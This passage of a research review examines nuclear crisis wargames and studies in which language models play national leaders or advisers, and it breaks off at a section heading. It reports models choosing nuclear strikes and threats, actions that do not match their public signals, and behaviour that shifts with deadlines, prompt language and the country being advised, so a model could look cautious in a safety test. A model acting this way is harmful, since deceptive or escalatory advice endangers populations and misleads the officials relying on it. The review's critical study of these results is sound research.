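Teams of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the milder crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the territory. In the severe one, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would very probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The remaining teams were told both of these things or neither.

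Each team chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan, and then each player filled in a survey. Teams had no live opponent, nobody adjudicated their moves, and the severe crisis did not depend on what a team had done in the milder one. This made the teams' answers easy to compare, but unlike in most wargames, players never faced the consequences of their decisions.

| The team's situation | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used the cyber weapon, severe crisis | Nuclear use, severe crisis |
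|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Has the weapon and is vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no weapon | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

In this game, no team that was only vulnerable used its nuclear weapons early, although many theorists expect a state that fears losing control of its nuclear forces to do so. About half of the players on those teams said in the severe crisis that the vulnerability had made them more restrained, and some doubted that their own weapons would work.

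The vulnerability of their nuclear command led some teams to hand launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. The wargame shows that players will sometimes automate retaliation to protect a threatened deterrent, as the Soviet Union did with Perimetr, but Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams made such plans.

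Schneider and colleagues conclude that the greater danger is overconfidence in cyber weapons. This is only partly convincing, because the organisers told the teams that the weapon was very likely to succeed, and believing a briefing isn't overconfidence. Their better evidence comes from teams without the weapon. In the severe crisis, just over 30 percent of these teams included a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command in their plans, although their handouts said they had no access to it.

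The cyber weapon also encouraged other attacks. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four included a cyberattack. Nineteen combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. AI is relevant because it can help attackers find flaws in software. If the game is a good guide, a state confident that it can exploit such a flaw may be more dangerous than the state that fears the attack.

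### SIGNAL and smaller nuclear weapons

A larger experiment produced far more nuclear use. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) asked whether leaders are more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have smaller, more precise ones. They analysed 425 online games of SIGNAL, with 1,275 players from a Berkeley laboratory, an online marketplace for small tasks and other sources.

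Three players compete for up to five rounds to build cities and bases, gather resources and avoid losing territory. Two of them have nuclear weapons. In each round, players place tokens on the map and lay cards face down to threaten or bluff, then carry out some of the actions and count their resources. The rules replace a referee. Lakkaraju and Reddie say the online version takes 60 to 90 minutes. In 209 games, the nuclear-armed players had only large weapons, which permanently destroy six squares. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons, which destroy one square, and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

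The smaller weapons made almost no difference. Reddie and Goldblum report their results as log odds, 0.981 for the games without smaller weapons and 0.021 more for the games with them. Converted into probabilities, these are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.981}} \approx 72.7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.002}} \approx 73.1\%$$

The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Its 95 percent interval runs from a one-third decrease in the odds of nuclear use to an increase of more than half.

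Reddie and Goldblum got a different answer from a survey in which 208 people responded to similar crises on paper. Having the smaller weapons raised the share who recommended some kind of nuclear use from about a third to more than 60 percent. One likely reason is that people could choose as many options as they liked, and those with smaller weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. When only each person's top recommendation counted, the figures were about 9 and 15 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers who test whether an AI system makes people more willing to use nuclear weapons could easily make the same mistake by giving one group more options.

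### Games about AI

Experimental games about AI in a nuclear crisis are still rare and small. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a nuclear-armed country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. Half the groups received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, which were unknown to the others. The rival followed a script that escalated from a dispute to missile strikes on the ally and finally to attacks on the players' own satellites and early-warning radars.

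In the opening round, each player chose three of 24 responses, and the choices of the two sets of players did not differ significantly. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about 15 players in each set, even a difference of 30 versus 60 percent in the share choosing a particular response would probably not have been statistically significant. Players also talked to others in their room, so their choices were not fully independent.

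The players' discussions are more informative. Both sets of players wanted more surveillance of the rival. Those who knew about its AI worried that an automated warning system might mistake the extra surveillance for preparations to attack. Those who didn't know wanted the surveillance partly to find out whether the rival had such a system. So uncertainty about a rival's AI could lead a country to increase surveillance, which the AI might misread. CSIS also concludes that not knowing about a rival's AI makes escalation more likely once conventional fighting has begun.

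The players in those games had no AI adviser of their own. A tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) came closer to providing one, and its participants gave very little weight to information from AI tools. This is some evidence against the fear that leaders will defer to AI. But people who first use a system in an exercise have little reason to trust it. Officers who had seen it perform well for years might become complacent, which is one of Rautenbach's main worries.

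In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national-security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China over two moves, and teams had to set the rules for using an AI-enabled weapon. The organisers varied how accurate the AI was and how well its crew had been trained. Even with only three players per team, there would be about 35 teams, or about nine for each of the four combinations of accuracy and training. The paper mainly compares the experts' choices with those of language models.

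In August 2025 Rautenbach was still urging governments and funders to pay for experiments that compare teams with and without AI decision support. In September 2026 an article on the website War on the Rocks called for a scientific programme of repeated games that include AI, to "move beyond anecdote".

### What the numbers mean

Suppose that 20 teams play a crisis and three of them use nuclear weapons. The observed rate is 15 percent, but another 20 teams might behave differently. A 95 percent interval covers the underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end, $p_L$, is the rate at which three or more teams would use nuclear weapons only 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper end, $p_U$, is the rate at which three or fewer would:

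$$\sum_{k=3}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{20-k}=0.025 \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{20-k}=0.025$$

The interval runs from about 3 to 38 percent. With 60 nuclear uses among 400 teams, it would narrow to about 12 to 19 percent.

Even the narrower interval describes only what similar people would do in the same game. Nuclear weapons featured in 9 percent of the plans for Schneider and colleagues' severe crisis and in 73 percent of SIGNAL games. That gap is too large to be chance, but differences in design can explain it. SIGNAL players competed for points on a board, while Schneider and colleagues' players imagined themselves as ministers of a country under invasion. Neither figure estimates how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, and CSIS (2024) states that its own nuclear wargames did not address that likelihood.

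The difference between two versions of the same game is better evidence. If Schneider and colleagues had about 28 teams in each of their four conditions, the percentages in the table mean that nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine had the cyber weapon. Half of the teams had that weapon, so if it had made no difference, the chance of all nine coming from that half would be about 1 in 700. The game therefore supports the claim that having such a weapon makes players more willing to use nuclear weapons, but it is weak evidence of how willing they are.

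### Whether players behave like leaders

Players know that nobody dies in a wargame, which could make them reckless, or cautious if they worry about how they look to colleagues. SIGNAL provides a small test, because players know which round is the last and that nobody can retaliate after it. In the games with only large weapons, the share with nuclear use fell from 73 to 61 percent when Reddie and Goldblum excluded the last round. If those games all ran to five rounds, a game that reached the last round without nuclear use had about a 30 percent chance of it in that round, compared with an average of 21 percent in each earlier round. In the games that also had smaller weapons, the share fell only from 73 to 66 percent, and on the same assumption nuclear use was no more likely in the last round than in earlier ones. This is at most weak evidence that players were bolder when nobody could retaliate,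 and some may have used nuclear weapons late because they needed time to build up their forces.

Defenders reply that good games feel real. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Thomas Schelling's games months before the Cuban missile crisis, said during the crisis that it showed how realistic the games were. His remark is good evidence that discussions in the games resembled those in the crisis, but it doesn't show that a president would make the same choice as someone playing a president.

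Most players have never held high office either, and the evidence on whether that matters is mixed. Pauly found that American officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Reddie and Goldblum found negligible differences in overall nuclear use between games with more and fewer players who had degrees, security jobs or knowledge of nuclear issues. They also cite research by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that found few gaps between elites and the public. But their result doesn't contradict Pauly's, because people with security jobs who sign up for an online game aren't comparable to national security advisers.

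In SIGNAL, players who said they knew about nuclear issues were less likely to use nuclear weapons first, though the evidence was weak. Games with more players from security jobs were more likely to involve the largest weapons. "Expertise" may therefore be too broad a category to predict whether a player will be cautious.

Groups can matter as much as individuals. One player acting as head of state in Schneider and colleagues' game reported being overruled and impeached for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A real cabinet may restrain a leader in the same way, but a US president has sole authority to order nuclear use and could ignore the cabinet.

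### Crises that designers build in

Designers usually start close to the brink, because a game in which nothing happens would waste the players' time. The results are therefore conditional on the crisis occurring, like the estimates from the Carnegie Endowment's workshops. If a crisis as severe as the one in Schneider and colleagues' game happened once a century, and real cabinets behaved exactly like the players, the 9 percent result would imply a yearly risk of 0.09 percent. The game provides no information about how often such crises happen.

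*Politically unthinkable* criticises nuclear-use scenarios for leaving out how hard it is politically for a leader to cross the nuclear threshold. This omission could make nuclear use too common in a game. But players don't always do what the design encourages. The designers of a Cold War game called DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players acting as American policymakers still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

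An artificial crisis matters less when researchers compare two versions of a game, because both contain the same crisis, but it can still affect how much the results differ. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of Schneider and colleagues' crises, with or without the cyber weapon, so running only that crisis would have shown no effect on nuclear use. Researchers who had run only the severe crisis might have expected the effect in every crisis.

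Secrecy is harder to work around, because designers outside government don't know what cyber weapons or AI systems states have and must invent them. Schneider and colleagues chose a cyber weapon more powerful than any state is likely to have, reasoning that if even this had no effect, they could rule out an effect from weaker ones. It did have an effect, so researchers still need to test a more realistic weapon.

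Officials' own games are more realistic, but the records can stay closed for decades. The US government declassified only part of the Proud Prophet file, in 2012. Ludvik points out that officials are more willing to release what players said than what weapons could do, which makes old games unusually good sources on how officials argue. But these games can't show how today's officials would argue if an AI system were involved. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls exercises and wargames on the subject "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can reproduce all of nuclear command in a real crisis.

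An experiment on AI advice would also need many players. Suppose that 10 percent of teams without an AI adviser use nuclear weapons and 20 percent of teams with one do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, the number of teams in each condition must be about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.1\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.8}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

With five players to a team, that is almost 2,000 people, more than three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited in two years. A study of a more common outcome would need fewer teams. If the AI adviser raised the share of teams that put their nuclear forces on alert from 30 to 60 percent, about 40 teams in each condition would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would then need a separate estimate of how much an alert raises the chance of nuclear use.

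## Language models as players and as panellists

An experiment on AI advice that needs almost 2,000 human players could take years to run. Language models can play thousands of crises at little cost, and they write down reasons for every move. Researchers have therefore begun to use them in place of human players in crisis games and, more recently, in place of experts on a panel.

These games directly test how a model would behave as a government's adviser, provided that the game resembles real use. They are evidence of how human leaders would behave only if somebody has shown that the model chooses as leaders do. Headlines about the games often confuse the two.

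Cheap runs also solve only part of the statistical problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model chooses nuclear options across crises in general, and runs each of $m$ scenarios $n$ times. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the spread between scenarios and $\sigma_r$ the spread between runs of the same scenario. If these are 20 and 30 percentage points, 76 scenarios with five runs each give a standard error of 2.8 points. With 1,000 runs each, it is still 2.3 points. Only more scenarios would reduce it much further.

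### The first games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated 14-day crises among eight invented countries. In each game, one of five language models played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model in these simulations escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in *Human vs. Machine*, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the comparison showed that models can be more aggressive than experts and that their answers shift with the scenario. The US-China game offered no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more willing than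 experts to use nuclear weapons.

### Payne's 21 games

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the signal.

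The actions came from a 30-step escalation ladder. Payne gave each step a value, which the models did not see.

| Steps | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concessions | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdrawal, symbolic restraint |
| 1 return to the start | 0 | Forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| 11 non-nuclear steps | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| 4 nuclear signals and threats | 125 to 350 | Moving weapons forward, a test explosion |
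| 3 limited nuclear attacks | 450 to 725 | A strike on a military target |
| 2 strategic threats | 850 and 950 | Threatening to destroy cities |
| 1 strategic nuclear war | 1000 | Attacking the capital and population centres |

Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), all except GPT-5.2's game against itself. He counts every game in which at least one side reached 450 or above on the ladder, a range that includes two strategic threats in which nobody fires anything. His count also includes the results of accidents, which pushed some nuclear-level actions one to three steps higher than the player had chosen. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of games.

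At most 11 percent of the models' choices were at 450 or above, so the 95 percent figure is not the share of decisions. An appendix lists 28 such choices before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had made one in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658. AI Frontiers, although critical of this kind of research, writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". It also says a New York Post headline was accurate in describing AI models as more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's study had no human players, so it can't support that comparison.

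The models differed considerably. The percentages below cover the 14 times each model played a side, including both sides of its game against itself. The wins include only games against other models.

| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
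| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At low levels of escalation, Claude usually did what it had signalled, but once the crisis turned nuclear it often went further. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it was the only model that deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times by accident, after choosing escalation levels of 950 and 725.

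No model chose any of the eight concessions. Nuclear attacks and threats also rarely made an opponent back down. The paper gives conflicting figures for this and for outright victories, but the differences don't change the overall findings. After an action at 450 or above, opponents de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to the main text and 14 percent according to the appendix. The share of games that ended in outright victory is 86 percent in the text but 90 percent when calculated from a table.

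### Deadlines and the scoring rule

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the players knew this. GPT-5.2's play differed most between the two types of game. Its median highest level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it reached 450 or above in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 55.

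However, the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. In one, the briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. In another, the government was about to be overthrown and the briefing said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The best evidence that deadlines matter comes from a contest over mineral rights, where GPT-5.2 reached between 450 and 725 in both of its games even though nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 could easily have appeared cautious in a safety test without deadlines.

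The scoring rule is a larger problem. The side that acted higher on the escalation ladder generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Threats to destroy cities earned less territory until one side had reached 450 on the ladder. Payne finds that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, as Herman Kahn argued, but the rules partly guarantee this result. They also penalised concessions, and several briefings warned that backing down would lead to a series of further defeats.

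Payne anticipates the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave in certain ways. He replies that each model played both superpowers and kept its own style, and that the three behaved very differently in the same setting. That is a good answer to the claim that the setting dictated their behaviour, but it doesn't address the objection about scoring, because all three played by the same rules. It also doesn't make the models' behaviour independent evidence for theories of deterrence. Their training text includes decades of writing on strategy, so when they reason like Kahn or Thomas Schelling, they may be repeating that writing.

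### Asking the same question again

Later in 2026, Jensen and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

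In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

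The answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The rate of nuclear options depended more on which country the model advised than on added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. The average rate was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. The added sentences changed the rate by between −1.3 and +8.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of strike. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since states have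 different nuclear doctrines, and a quarter of the reviewed answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

A model's caution about escalation also poorly predicted its other advice. Gemini was the model that most often recommended no escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 percent of its answers. All eight models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

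### Changing the language

Even the language of the prompt can greatly change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory, without risk of retaliation. The models' side was losing, level or already winning. Each model made the decision 30 times per situation in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched.

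| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language. The remaining two, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, launched less often in Japanese than in English in every case where they had launched in English.

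Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the model was already winning and the prompt was in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. It had launched in 40 percent with the original English prompt, which had no such instruction, so telling it to reason in the language it was already using more than doubled the launch rate.

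Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and notes that Claude's Japanese reasoning often mentioned civilian lives or moral duty, which the prompt did not. This explanation is plausible but unproven. French does not have the same history, yet it also cut Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when the model was already winning. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so small differences in wording could also have contributed, but they can't explain the results when the prompt stayed in English and only the reasoning language changed.

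GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, which makes it a useful test of how much depends on the game.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 or above | 1 of 6 sides played |
| Payne, deadline | Reached 450 or above | 8 of 8 sides played |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended nuclear use | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | Launched at a defenceless opponent | 93 to 100% of runs |

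These percentages measure different things, and a long game offers many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question. Even so, no single "willingness to use nuclear weapons" could describe this model. Results for one version also may not carry over to another. When the score was level and the prompt was in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, launched in none.

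### Making models less escalatory

If a prompt's wording can make a model more aggressive, different wording can also make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this with one small model, Mistral-7B, in a version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They changed the prompt's wording or lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and ran the game ten times under each condition.

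| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt reduced the score by only 8 percent. No nuclear actions occurred with the de-escalation prompt, but they were already rare without it, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games.

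Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that an operator can make the model they tested less escalatory, but they don't justify so broad a conclusion. A government would have to choose the cautious prompt and keep using it in a crisis, when an anxious official might instead tell the model that the country's survival was at stake. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is cautious. Their score also doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would score very well.

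### Whether the advice would reach a leader

AI Frontiers objects that such studies are unrealistic, because leaders would not defer to a machine on a nuclear decision. It adds that a system trusted to decide would have to withstand deliberate deception by an enemy, which has proved very hard. Voters would punish a leader who proposed it, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear strikes, because most targets are large and chosen in advance. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped to find and strike thousands of moving targets, but AI Frontiers knows of no link between AI and the decision to go to war.

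A simple formula shows what this objection means for an estimate. Let $u$ be the chance that a leader would use nuclear weapons in a given crisis without AI advice, $a$ the chance that the model recommends it, and $w$ the chance that the leader simply does what the model recommends. The overall chance of nuclear use is then

$$(1-w)\,u + w\,a$$

Suppose the chance of nuclear use is 2 percent when leaders decide without the model ($u$) and 20 percent when they follow it ($a$). If leaders follow the model 5 percent of the time ($w$), the overall chance rises to 2.9 percent, a relative risk of 1.45. With the same $w$, the chance falls to 1.9 percent if the model never recommends nuclear use. If leaders never follow the model, the chance stays at 2 percent for any value of $a$. Games between models can help estimate only $a$. AI Frontiers argues that $w$ is close to zero, and only studies with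 human decision-makers can test that.

The researchers had already conceded part of this point. Payne wrote in February, four months before the AI Frontiers commentary, that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He expects AI to help with choosing targets, judging how far a conflict might escalate and communicating in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues likewise argue that models may shape the assessments and options that reach a leader.

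This is a good reason to study the models, but it weakens the case for studying them in the role of head of state. A test closer to real use would have some officers prepare options for a leader with a model's help and others without it, then compare the lists. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use. When they let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 19 percent of escalation answers.

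Payne also hopes to use model games to learn about human crises, once researchers have established where models reason like people. That work has barely started. None of the studies by Payne, Jensen and colleagues, or Touchent had people play the same game or answer the same questions as the models. Until researchers make that comparison, a high rate of nuclear use among models is evidence only about those models under those rules, and can't be used to estimate how often leaders would use nuclear weapons.

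### Models as members of an expert panel

Language models can also answer the questions that researchers put to experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the Delphi method by having a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. Another copy of the model summarised their estimates and reasons between rounds. A human panel can take months to organise, but researchers can rerun this simulated panel whenever the evidence changes.

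None of Lorenz and Fritz's tests concerned war. They first asked the panel to estimate how often AI agents had succeeded at cybersecurity tasks in three published benchmarks, where the answers were known. The panel saw the other agents' results and estimated the missing one. For the two most advanced models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the other agents' average as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became much worse, which suggests that the models had been using relevant information.

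Next they compared the model panels with human experts in three earlier studies. Malcolm Murray and colleagues had asked two human panels how likely an attacker was to develop malware successfully with help from AI. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by an average of 5 percentage points. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6 and could not have agreed closely with both.

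In a study of ransomware by Steve Barrett and colleagues, the model panels came close to the human medians for probabilities, but less close for open-ended numbers, such as the number of attackers. In a study of sea-level rise, both models had a median estimate of about 65 millimetres for the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' 120. Across the three studies, the gaps between models and humans tended to be largest where the panels had to extrapolate furthest from observations.

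Nuclear war in a world with advanced AI is very far outside the available data. The cybersecurity panels could compare the missing agent with up to 22 others, but a panel estimating nuclear risk has no similar worlds with known rates of nuclear war to use for comparison. An average error of 5 percentage points is also small for a success rate of 50 percent, but it is too large to distinguish the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate for nuclear catastrophe from the experts' 5 percent.

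A language model's agreement with nuclear experts would prove little, because nobody knows whether the experts are right. The model may also have read their published forecasts, in which case its agreement would add no evidence. Lorenz and Fritz avoided this problem in the two cybersecurity comparisons by choosing studies published after the models' training data ended. Researchers on nuclear risk would need to take a similar precaution by comparing models' answers with a new expert survey before releasing its results.

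A panel of models also contains less independent judgement than it appears to. In the ransomware study, different invented experts played by the same model gave first-round estimates that differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 after they had seen the summary. The same invented expert played by different models still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. If the errors of $k$ panellists have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the panel is worth only

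$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent panellists. With a correlation of 0.9, five are worth about 1.09 and a thousand are worth 1.11. Close agreement within such a panel is therefore a poor sign of certainty. The ranges that the panellists gave for the cybersecurity tasks contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The method looks more useful for improving a survey of people. In the ransomware study, the question was how much money an attacker would receive if the victim paid. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the model panellists mistakenly multiplied the two. Their written reasons revealed the misunderstanding, and clearer wording brought their estimates much closer to those of the human experts. Before asking a hundred specialists to spend nine hours on a survey, researchers could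 test a draft question about "AI in nuclear command" in the same way, to see whether panellists think the term includes software that schedules maintenance.

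## Red teams that challenge an estimate

A red team can be players who take the enemy's side in a wargame, engineers who attack a computer system to find its faults, or analysts who look for errors in somebody's reasoning. Anyone checking an estimate of AI's effect on nuclear risk should test both the system and the reasoning, because the estimate could be wrong even if the system passes the engineers' test. Suppose a defence ministry claims that an AI filter will halve the false alarms in its early-warning system. Engineers could feed the filter deceptive radar data to see whether it raises an alarm. Analysts could ask why the ministry expects the officers on duty to check alarms as carefully as before.

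### How to attack an analysis

In a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a group imagines that its estimate has proved badly wrong. Each member writes down why, and the group compares reasons. This makes it easier to criticise an estimate that the boss likes.

The evidence for premortems is limited. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations for an event if they were told it had definitely happened. In 2010 Klein and two colleagues had 178 people review a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than listing pros and cons did. Neither study showed that the reasons people gave were correct, and lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A panel that concludes that AI has no effect on nuclear risk should hold two premortems, one assuming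 that its estimate was too low and one assuming that it was too high, because holding only one would tend to push the estimate up or down, depending on which error it assumed.

A devil's advocate argues against the group's conclusion whether or not they believe the argument. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to do this after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. The method's weakness is that colleagues know the advocate is playing a role. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups had more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced a devil's advocate.

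An organisation can also give the same data to competing teams, which work separately and then debate their results. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

### Team B

The best-known competing team re-examined US estimates of Soviet nuclear forces in 1976. US intelligence agencies produced these National Intelligence Estimates jointly under the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the estimates understated the Soviet build-up, and in August 1975 it asked President Ford for a competing analysis. CIA director William Colby resisted the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it.

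Of the three outside panels, one studied Soviet air defences at low altitude, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet policy and objectives (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as "Team B".

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the episode in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Members of the advisory board had helped choose the panels, and the committee concluded that the make-up of Pipes's panel had determined the outcome in advance. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents. The two technical panels worked much better, and the sides engaged with each other's arguments.

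Pipes's panel also had a one-sided task. According to extracts from its report in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), it was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested, but not whether they were less ambitious.

The panel accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. It argued that Soviet leaders did not accept that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and sought the ability to fight and win one. It also argued that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, and forecast that the Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984.

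By 1984 the Soviet Union had deployed only 235 of the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. The number built and the number deployed differ slightly, but this is unlikely to explain a twofold gap. The same commentary cites a 1989 review which found that the CIA's annual estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat. If so, Team B raised an estimate that was already too high. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, who found that growth in Soviet military spending began to slow just as the panel was describing an intense build-up. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on CIA estimates, judged that nearly all of the panel's criticisms were wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*.

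The charge of mirror-imaging has held up better. In interviews after the Cold War, which History News Network summarised, Soviet officials said they had understood why Washington considered their heavy land-based missiles destabilising. They built them anyway, because the missiles were cheaper and the country's geography made submarines hard to deploy. They also said they had felt insecure even when they had more of these missiles than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. The panel was right that Soviet leaders did not reason like American planners, but it mistook much of their fear for ambition. The officials had a reason to present themselves as defensive, so their recollections don't settle the question.

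The panel's reasoning also made its view of Soviet aims hard to disprove. The panel attributed Soviet caution to an unfavourable balance of power, and treated Soviet involvement in Angola as a sign of growing boldness. If a state is equally likely to be cautious whether its aims are aggressive or defensive, its caution isn't evidence for either. A red team should have to say what behaviour would count against its conclusion.

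### When a red team shares one view

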